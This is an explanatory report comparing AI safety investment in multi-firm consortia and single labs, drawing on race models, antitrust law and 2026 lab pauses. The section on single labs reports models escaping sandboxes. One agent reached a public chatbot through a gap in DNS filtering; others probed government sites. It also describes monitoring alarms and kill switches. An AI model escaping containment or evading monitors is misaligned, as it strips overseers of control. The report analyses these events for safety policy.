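# Safety investment in multi-firm AI consortia and in single labs

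## What is being compared, and what counts as safety investment

In a consortium, several firms or states jointly fund and govern a shared activity while remaining separate bodies. Some people propose one for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The leading companies, perhaps with governments as partners, would stop building rival systems and develop frontier models in one shared project. Much of the case for this rests on safety, because labs in a race have a reason to skimp on it that a joint project might not have. But a joint project has several owners, each of whom can hope that another will pay for safety, and all of whom may have to agree before the project can act.

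Safety investment means using money, staff or computing power, or accepting delay, to lower the chance that a system causes serious harm. A single lab is one AI company that decides alone on its research, safety work and releases. Whether a consortium would invest more than a single lab, or sooner, depends first on what would exist without the consortium.

### Three comparisons

If a consortium takes in every leading lab and the members close their own frontier projects, the alternative to it is a race between those labs. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models such a race as a contest in which each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. With three labs and an illustrative set of assumptions, the racers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists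 in every field. Under a common rule, a limit that binds every competitor at once, they would take 69 months. These figures come from a hypothetical scenario, not from data on real labs, but they suggest that the gain from such a consortium would come from ending the race. A regulation that bound every lab could bring the same gain without a consortium.

A consortium reduces risk less when some labs stay outside it and keep racing. Gan finds that when one lab slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. Two or three labs that slowed down together would probably face the same problem on a larger scale. They might even use their pooled chips and staff to outrun the labs outside. Because outsiders may speed up in response to a consortium, this comparison should use the industry's total safety budget rather than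 the members' budgets alone.

The third alternative is a single lab without rivals. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines a version in which the US government brings the development of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across the board) into one project under its direct control. The government could shut out other American developers by monopolising the necessary computing power. Ending the domestic race is not an advantage of a consortium over such a project, since both would end it. The two still differ in governance, because a consortium has several members who can check one another and who also have to agree. A lack of domestic rivals does not guarantee care. According to the same paper, an incautious central project could do more damage to national security than the status quo. It would also still have foreign rivals.

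### What the members share

Labs can cooperate in several ways without developing AI together. In the least demanding kind of consortium, members share information, such as reports of accidents and near misses or methods for testing models. In a second kind, they contribute staff, money or computing power to joint safety research. In a third, they set standards and arrange audits by agreeing on tests that a model has to pass and perhaps on who runs them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists all of these, along with agreements to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. Members of the most demanding kind of consortium develop AI together.

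How much the members of a consortium still race each other depends on the form of cooperation they choose. Labs that exchange accident reports still decide separately when to release a model, and each still gains by being first. A standard can serve as a common rule only if it limits what every competitor may do. Joint development reduces racing the most, because members who own the same model have no reason to race each other to build it, as long as none of them keeps a competing project of its own.

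Many past consortia were research joint ventures, whose members shared research but still competed in the product market. In Sematech, for example, fourteen American chipmakers shared a laboratory. ITER, in which seven members are building an experimental fusion reactor, is an example of shared development. No past consortium closely matches frontier AI, because none combined a commercial race, a product that improves within months and a danger that its own builders regard as possibly catastrophic. Most of the historical evidence also concerns research spending or delay rather than safety. A finding that firms cut their research budgets after joining a venture would be evidence about pooling in general, and applying it to safety budgets would require a further argument.

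### Measuring the investment

Even money and staff, the obvious things to count, are hard to classify as safety investment. A model that reliably follows instructions is both safer and easier to sell, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety investments are hard to separate from improvements in product quality. Competition should therefore push labs to spend considerable sums on preventing many types of accident. It is less clear that competition would push them to prevent harms that fall mostly on people other than the lab and its customers.

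Delay counts as safety investment because safety work takes time. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the "alignment tax" as a burden on both computing power and time. In Gan's scenario, time matters more. If every racing lab raised the safety share of its computing power from 5 to 25 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent, while the slower common pace would bring it down to 4.1 percent.

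However, a project delayed by a contract dispute among its members has not invested in safety unless somebody uses the extra months to find and fix dangers. Delay can even do harm in Gan's equations. If all the danger came at a constant rate from models in use, and none came from training stronger ones, slower development would only lengthen the exposure.

Four measures are useful:

- the total amount spent;
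- the share of all resources that goes to safety;
- the timing, meaning how early the work happens relative to the models it is meant to protect;
- the useful results per unit spent.

The timing of safety investment should be compared separately because safety knowledge accumulates. In Gan's model, one year of safety research at the starting rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise have been. The same year of research protects much less if it is done after the strongest models exist. Results per unit of spending should also be compared separately because spending has diminishing returns. Gan assumes that a lab that quadruples its computing power for safety learns only one and a half times as fast.

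A consortium can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose three hypothetical labs each have a yearly budget of $1 billion and spend $100 million of it on safety. Each lab spends $60 million of that building much the same set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and $40 million on work that nobody else is doing. They don't share their results. They then form a consortium, build the tests once, continue their separate work, and share both the tests and that work. They spend the savings on making models more capable. Negotiations over who will build the tests take nine months.

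| Measure | Three labs apart | Consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Total safety spending | $300 million | $180 million |
| Share of combined budgets | 10% | 6% |
| Tests ready | Month 12 | Month 21 |
| Distinct work per dollar spent | $0.60 | $1.00 |
| Safety work each lab can use | $100 million | $180 million |

By the first three measures the consortium has made things worse, but it spends nothing on duplicate work, and each lab can use nearly twice as much safety work as before. Whether the public is safer depends on facts not in the table. If the labs release dangerous models between months 12 and 21, the delay in testing may outweigh all the savings. Duplication also has some value, because three teams working separately may catch faults that one team would miss. The members could also have kept the saved $120 million in safety, which would have held total spending level while the results grew.

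### Four effects of acting together

The nine months of negotiation in the example illustrate decision speed, the time between seeing that a decision is needed and acting on it. Slowness may help safety when a consortium is deciding whether to release a model, because testers get longer to look for faults. It is a handicap when someone must shut down a model that is already misbehaving, or when a safety team needs more chips this month.

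Free-riding means benefiting from safety work that others pay for while contributing less than one's share. Suppose a set of tests costs 90 and is worth 40 to each of three labs. No lab will pay 90 to gain 40, although the tests are worth 120 to the three together. A self-interested lab pays only when its own benefit *b* exceeds the cost *c*, but a group of *n* such labs gains whenever *nb* exceeds *c*. A consortium can solve this problem by charging each member 30. It can also make the problem worse if contributions are voluntary and every member expects to receive the results anyway. One benefit of free-riding is that a careless lab that would never have paid for the tests may still run them if they are free.

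A consortium also changes how much its members know about each other's work. Economists use "spillover" for the fraction of one firm's research result that reaches other firms without payment. If a lab finds that a training method produces deceptive models, sharing that result widely keeps other labs from repeating the mistake. But research on how models behave can also make them more capable, and labs that exchange such findings may all progress faster. Gan notes that published findings also reach foreign rivals.

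A veto point is a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop a decision. A consortium member with doubts about a new model can veto its release, but it can also veto the purchase of computing power for safety tests, perhaps because its share of the bill looks too high. When members disagree about releasing a model, the most cautious member decides if release requires everyone's consent, while the least cautious member decides if blocking release requires everyone's consent.

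### What American antitrust law allows

Most of the companies in question are American, and American law makes some forms of cooperation much easier for them than others. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without studying the industry in detail. They judge the rest under the rule of reason, examining the business and the restraint's history and purpose to decide whether the agreement promotes or suppresses competition. Arguing that an agreement protects public safety does not settle that question. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on members bidding against each other on price by arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme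 Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and left exceptions for particular industries to Congress.

Congress eased antitrust rules for joint research in 1984 and for joint production in 1993. Under the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, courts must apply the rule of reason to ventures for research, testing or the exchange of research findings. This protection is automatic, according to the Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA*. If a venture also notifies the authorities, who then publish a notice, it risks only actual damages in a lawsuit instead of the usual triple damages. The Federal Register's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* records that MLCommons, an AI consortium, has used this procedure.

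The Act does not cover agreements that divide a market or limit what members produce outside the venture. Felstead concludes that it would probably protect labs that design and run safety tests together, but perhaps not labs that agree to pause development. A contract to pause could count as a restriction of output, which courts ordinarily treat as illegal per se. A lab that pauses on its own runs little risk because it makes no agreement, and labs that pause because a law requires it do not violate antitrust law. The law therefore favours joint spending over agreed pauses. It also creates a problem for a consortium meant to replace several racing labs, because members would have to give up their own frontier research, and the Act does not cover restrictions on members' other research unless the venture reasonably needs them to protect proprietary information.

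There is currently little official guidance on cooperation between competitors. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines on the subject in December 2024 and took public comments on a replacement until April 2026. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have meanwhile sought an exemption that would let them slow down together. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted the agencies to explain what they would permit. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that uncertainty may deter a lab from joining safety work that a court would have upheld, because the lab does not want to be the test case.

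## What single AI labs do for safety while they compete

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, compete for customers, staff and the lead in frontier AI. In 2026 each stopped or postponed some of its training for safety reasons. A consortium would have to improve on what such labs already do alone, and the first difficulty is finding out how much they do.

### Money, staff and computing power

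In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to study how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote when he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the matter told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that the team never received close to the promised share. OpenAI had published no yearly schedule, so outsiders could not have noticed the shortfall as it built up.

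Another figure of about 20 percent, from 2026, is the computing cost of the automated systems that now monitor OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A lab that spends this much on monitoring its models may still spend very little on finding out why they misbehave.

After its models broke out of test environments during outside security evaluations, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and paused non-essential training, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. Some of those engineers may be keeping the service running for paying customers, which a lab would want even if its models posed no danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company has always devoted a "substantial fraction"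 of its efforts to studying AI's risks, addressing them and informing the public, but that phrase could mean a tenth or a third.

None of these figures is a total safety budget, and they are in different units, so they cannot be used to determine which lab spends more or whether a consortium would spend a larger share.

### How quickly one lab can stop

The evidence on speed is better. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused frontier training for two weeks after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where a lab runs a model it does not yet trust. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also shifted resources towards safety. Under the new alarm procedure, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring tools must alert the safety, security and research teams within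 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run.

On 20 September another model, an agent that carries out tasks by itself, escaped its training sandbox while working on an information search. It first tried to reach search engines directly and failed. Then it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot. 北京商报 reports that the alarm went off within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it and stepped in three minutes later. The model's reward system already penalised such escapes. OpenAI also blocked the route at two separate layers and permanently abandoned the training run, while ChatGPT stayed online throughout.

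During the resulting pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI did not train or evaluate any of its most capable models, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. This was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

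OpenAI can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of deciding to do so. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that does this, which covers every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers. If the system breaks down, the output stops too. This matters because an emergency stop failed when OpenAI needed it, before the September pause, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. The 35 seconds begin only once somebody has made the decision. A faster switch cannot shorten the time it takes a reviewer to hear of an escape, which was up to 18 minutes on 20 September, or the time the August procedure allows between detection and a pause, which is up to an hour. A consortium could install the same switch, but if its members had to consult one another before using it, that would probably take most of the time.

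Both OpenAI pauses followed an escape, so the company made this investment after the danger had appeared. It has since tried to do the work earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Its stated aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use.

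### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of time

In November, without an incident to prompt it, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei (2026) announced the decision at the end of the month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.

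After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human involvement.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this figure is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic delays one training run and does not stop its research. Its staff can keep finding better methods in smaller experiments, and the January run will benefit from them.

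The 14-day wait does more if Anthropic keeps to it the whole time AI is taking over AI research. Lifland expects it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

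These estimates come from one model of the future, and Lifland stresses their uncertainty. They also leave out some safety benefits. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the public benefits even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Still, the estimates are evidence against treating six weeks of postponed training as six extra weeks for safety research to catch up.

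Some critics find the measures almost worthless. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's plans to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the take-off of self-improvement from the most dangerous capability levels. Waiting 14 days for each would total 84 days.

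### Relaxing safeguards when a rival has weaker ones

Some labs' written safety rules also take competitors into account. Many AI companies publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply once a model has them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), reports that thirteen organisations had such a framework in October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) left themselves some room to judge their models against a rival's.

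These clauses are based on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what the world already faces. If a rival's model will already help a terrorist design a pathogen, a second model that gives the same help may seem to add little risk.

In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024 it said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025 with more conditions. It would have to rigorously confirm the rival's position, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival.

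The other four companies were vaguer. Google DeepMind, for instance, said it might adjust its security levels if publicly available models with similar abilities had weaker security. OpenAI has since written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, but still uses the framework it added the clause to.

A lab that wants to relax its safeguards on this ground would have to show three things, and Williams and colleagues find each of them difficult to show.

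1. **The rival's model has crossed the danger threshold.** Labs find this hard to determine even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards, it had not yet established whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, it might have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete or exaggerated.
2. **The rival's safeguards are weaker.** Companies keep some safeguards secret, and some cannot be seen in a model's behaviour. A lab may also be biased in favour of its own methods.
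3. **Relaxing would not meaningfully raise the total risk.** The answer depends on the kind of harm. With deliberate misuse, criminals would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. With accidents, such as bad medical advice, the risk grows with the number of people exposed, so a second careless model adds its own users to the total. With loss of control, two models that each carry an independent 1 percent chance of disaster carry almost 2 percent between them.

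The argument for the clauses is that safeguards take money and time, so a lab that keeps expensive ones after they have stopped making anyone safer wastes resources it could put into other safety work. It may also lose customers to the careless rival, leaving more people using the worse model. Williams and colleagues grant that this reasoning seems sensible at first sight.

Their main objection is that it lets the least responsible company set the standard for all. One defector could lead several labs to lower their safeguards at once. Safeguards could also decline slowly, through steps that each lab correctly judges to be small but that add up. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits this decline but doesn't prevent it, because a lab could still lower its safeguards almost to a careless competitor's level. The brief observes that an aircraft manufacturer could hardly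 persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor's planes had killed more people.

A consortium that shared test results and descriptions of safeguards would make the first two questions much easier to answer. A lab might learn that its rival is better protected than it had thought and keep its own safeguards, or it might get the proof of its rival's weakness that it needs before it can relax them. Only a common rule that set a minimum for every lab would stop a careless competitor from leading the others to drop below that minimum.

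### Criticism from the staff

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's 2023 team with Leike, added that such measures would work only if international and could make things worse if done badly.

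Others resigned. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, and called the company's culture "broken". The trade publication Digital Market Reports reported OpenAI's response that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. The two pauses support the claim that it slows down when needed. But a company can respond well to emergencies and still have habits that cause them, so the pauses do not settle Robinson's complaint.

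At a staff meeting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*), though agreement among competitors might be hard to reach. Anthropic changed its position over the same months. In August it pointed to a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web. In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and in November he delayed Anthropic's training.

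### One chain of command, several rivals

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to ask another company before it acted. OpenAI could write off a training run without agreeing with partners on how to divide the loss, and Anthropic could reassign its engineers without renegotiating each partner's share of the work. But a chief executive who can impose a measure in a day can usually lift it as quickly. Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait "as an experiment", and OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power depended on the people who made it remaining willing to keep it. A contract among several members would take longer to write but would be harder for any one of them to abandon.

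Competition can sometimes promote safety. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a lab adopts a responsible practice and rivals copy it so as not to lose talent. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. A consortium that absorbed every leading lab would weaken this pressure, because a dissatisfied researcher would have no comparable employer to move to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the recruiting effect is real but objects that a lab racing to set an example also makes its rivals race. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field.

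Restraint reduces a lab's lead. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half the lead of a lab that is three months ahead. Investors did not seem to mind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. Investors may have thought the measures would cost little, or expected a law that would hold back competitors as well.

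Amodei wants such a law to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the 14 days he has adopted voluntarily. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, compared with about four weeks for the 14-day wait. Amodei presents the 14 days as a small first step, so competition may not explain the whole difference. Still, he has so far not been willing to wait as long without a law that would also bind his rivals.

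## What models of the AI race predict when labs merge or accept a common rule

Economists' models of the AI race would predict Amodei's reluctance to wait longer without a law. They differ on how much a merger or a common rule would achieve and on whether competing labs could hold back without either.

### Trading safety for speed

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. In this model, each firm has a level of capability and gives up some speed to take precautions. The firm with the highest capability minus safety wins, and if it was careless, a disaster may strike everyone. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a firm minds a rival's victory compared with a disaster.

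In a simple race between two firms, less enmity lets the leader choose more safety. Let safety *s* run from 0 to 1 and equal the chance that the winner's AI causes no disaster. Winning safely is worth 1 to a firm, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The firms know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore stays behind as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*, which is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. Firms that owned part of each other would mind losing less,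 and a full merger would reduce enmity to zero.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of firms affects the race. In its model, each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

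There is also a critical market size below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a similar "suicide region", in which competition pushes firms to invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so. Both results contradict the hope that a large enough shared danger would make everyone hold back.

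In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below the critical market size, more money or computing power can make AGI safer because firms put some of it into safety, but above that size it makes AGI more dangerous. A plausible reason is that firms in a small market expect AGI to be worth having and want to protect it, while firms in a crowded market would rather not be racing and mainly want to avoid losing.

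A merger leaves fewer firms and gives the merged firm more resources. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. By the same logic, if the market stays above the critical size after a merger, the merged firm's added resources could partly offset the benefit of having fewer firms. The model also suggests that lab leaders may ask for regulation because industry-wide rules relieve their firms of the pressure to sacrifice safety, whether or not they care about the public.

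### The price of a month's delay

Gan quantifies the difference between racing and coordination. In the model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps that share constant. It uses 5 percent for safety and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab. Otherwise, each lab keeps its ordinary business value and one also wins a commercial prize.

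Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee a win. The parameter *κ* (kappa) sets how much each month of head start improves those odds. At Gan's value of 0.075, being a year ahead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab that is one year ahead of two rivals, who are level with each other, wins 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent when all three are level.

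Suppose three labs are moving at the same pace and one considers taking a month longer. The delay lowers that lab's expected value by 0.25 percent, the monthly discount rate (*r*), because money that arrives later is worth less. The value falls another 2.5 percent because the lab becomes less likely to win the prize, which Gan assumes makes up half of what the labs together stand to gain (*π* = 0.5). The lab therefore accepts a delay only if the delay lowers the industry's total hazard by at least 2.75 percent. Each lab contributes a third of that hazard, so a month's delay by all three would have to lower the total by at least 8.25 percent before any one of them would agree to its own delay.

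Gan calls this threshold the racing hurdle. For *N* labs it is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

The first term rises with the number of labs because each lab considers only its own share of the danger. The second term is the effect of the contest between labs.

| Independent labs | *Nr* | *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* | Hurdle per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.75% | 7.50% | 8.25% |
| Two | 0.50% | 3.75% | 4.25% |
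| One | 0.25% | 0 | 0.25% |

The table keeps *π* at 0.5 so that only the number of labs changes. Gan instead keeps the prize and each lab's ordinary value fixed. With two labs, the prize is then 60 percent of the total and the hurdle is 5.0 percent. A single lab has the same hurdle as labs under a common rule, because in both cases whoever decides weighs the whole danger and nobody gains by getting ahead.

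These percentages refer to cumulative hazard, which is the monthly hazard added up over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of *H* gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − exp(−*H*). When that probability is 75 percent, one month's reduction of 8.25 percent (0.0825 in *H*) lowers the probability to about 73 percent. Racing labs would therefore reject an extra month that lowered the probability by less than about two percentage points, while a single decision-maker would accept one that reduced the hazard by a thirty-third as much.

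### What the hurdles do to speed and risk

The different hurdles lead to very different speeds. The durations below are again the times until AI surpasses human scientists. Those in the last two rows come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the research shares given.

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
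| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| One of three labs adopts the common rule's pace | 0.06%; rivals 35% | About 20 for the rivals | 57% |
| Three racing labs, each with 25% for safety | 75% | About 16 | 53.6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and chose *κ* so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The first row is therefore an input, so the model is not evidence that real labs race this fast or run this much risk. It can only show how the outcome would change if the assumptions held.

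Under the common rule, capability research almost stops, and progress continues only because the labs' computing power doubles every six months. A consortium with foreign competitors could hardly slow down that much, so the row that limits the delay to 12 months may be more relevant. In that row, even the best common pace leaves a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the common rule's. A common rule then lowers the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the probability is below about 11.8 percent, no value of *κ* makes labs choose to spend half their computing power on research, because the danger is too small for them to hold back that much even without a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates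 of 5 to 10 percent. These estimates don't assume a full-speed race, so they aren't directly comparable, but readers who find them credible have reason to put less weight on these results.

Competition for the prize and the shared danger reinforce each other. If the prize no longer depended on speed, but each lab still counted only its own third of the danger, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent. If the labs still competed for the prize, but each counted all the danger from its own research, the probability would fall to 33 percent.

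The first of these cases resembles a consortium that shares profits. If labs split the prize equally no matter who won, their payoffs would be exactly those in Gan's case where speed earns no prize. Under these assumptions, profit-sharing alone would achieve nine tenths of what a common rule achieves, even if each lab still set its own pace. The second case is closer to strict liability for the damage a lab causes. *Strategic Preemption* also finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment, even when the danger is existential.

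### Slowing down alone, and spending more on safety

A lab that adopts the common rule's pace alone achieves only 27 percent of the risk reduction that the rule would bring if it bound every lab. Its rivals cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, which delays them by about two months. A milder cut, to a research share of 10 percent, has less effect. The rivals reduce their share only to 46 percent, and the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three labs made the same cut.

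According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita's model implies that when one company can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a lab's ordinary value, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan's main scenario lies on the boundary, where a small slowdown has no effect on rivals. Setting an example may therefore help, but nobody has measured how large the prize is relative to a lab's ordinary value.

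Raising safety spending without limiting speed is also partly self-defeating. When every racing lab must put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, it puts the remaining 75 percent into capability research and leaves none for customers. Because this safety work makes any given pace safer, the labs choose a faster one. The same objection applies to audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026 and which does not limit their speed.

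Similarly, labs race faster when safety research becomes more productive, as it might if they pooled it. If each month of research taught them 25 percent more, risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged pace, but only to 66 percent once the labs sped up. Across the productivity increases Gan tries, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit. A consortium that shared only safety research would still reduce risk in this model, by about two thirds to three quarters as much as if the labs' pace stayed the same.

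If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, the labs would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule, because nobody could get ahead and any lab that did more research would bring the whole industry closer to danger. This mechanism is related to the spillovers in economists' models of joint research. It works only if publication is complete and immediate, since a lag gives the lab that made the discovery a head start and secret research restores the reason to race.

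### When two firms can hold back unaided

In Gan's model, labs set their pace once, so none of them can respond when another speeds up. A voluntary pledge to go slowly therefore fails. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment, and finds that they sometimes keep to a slow pace without a merger or a law.

In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level safety has reached. Beyond that level, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate *β* with its rival's. The firms can race at top speed or pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety does.

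What they do depends on the "effective hazard", the constant level of danger that would make racing exactly as profitable as it is under the actual, changing danger. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race. Either firm can earn more by racing forever than by pacing, whatever the other does.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, both patterns are stable. Firms that expect each other to pace will pace, and firms that expect a race will race.
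- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is still stable, but unconditional racing is not.

When *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety moves at half of top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety moves at nine tenths of top speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by staying within safe limits. Greater patience has a similar effect if the danger grows as firms move further ahead of safety.

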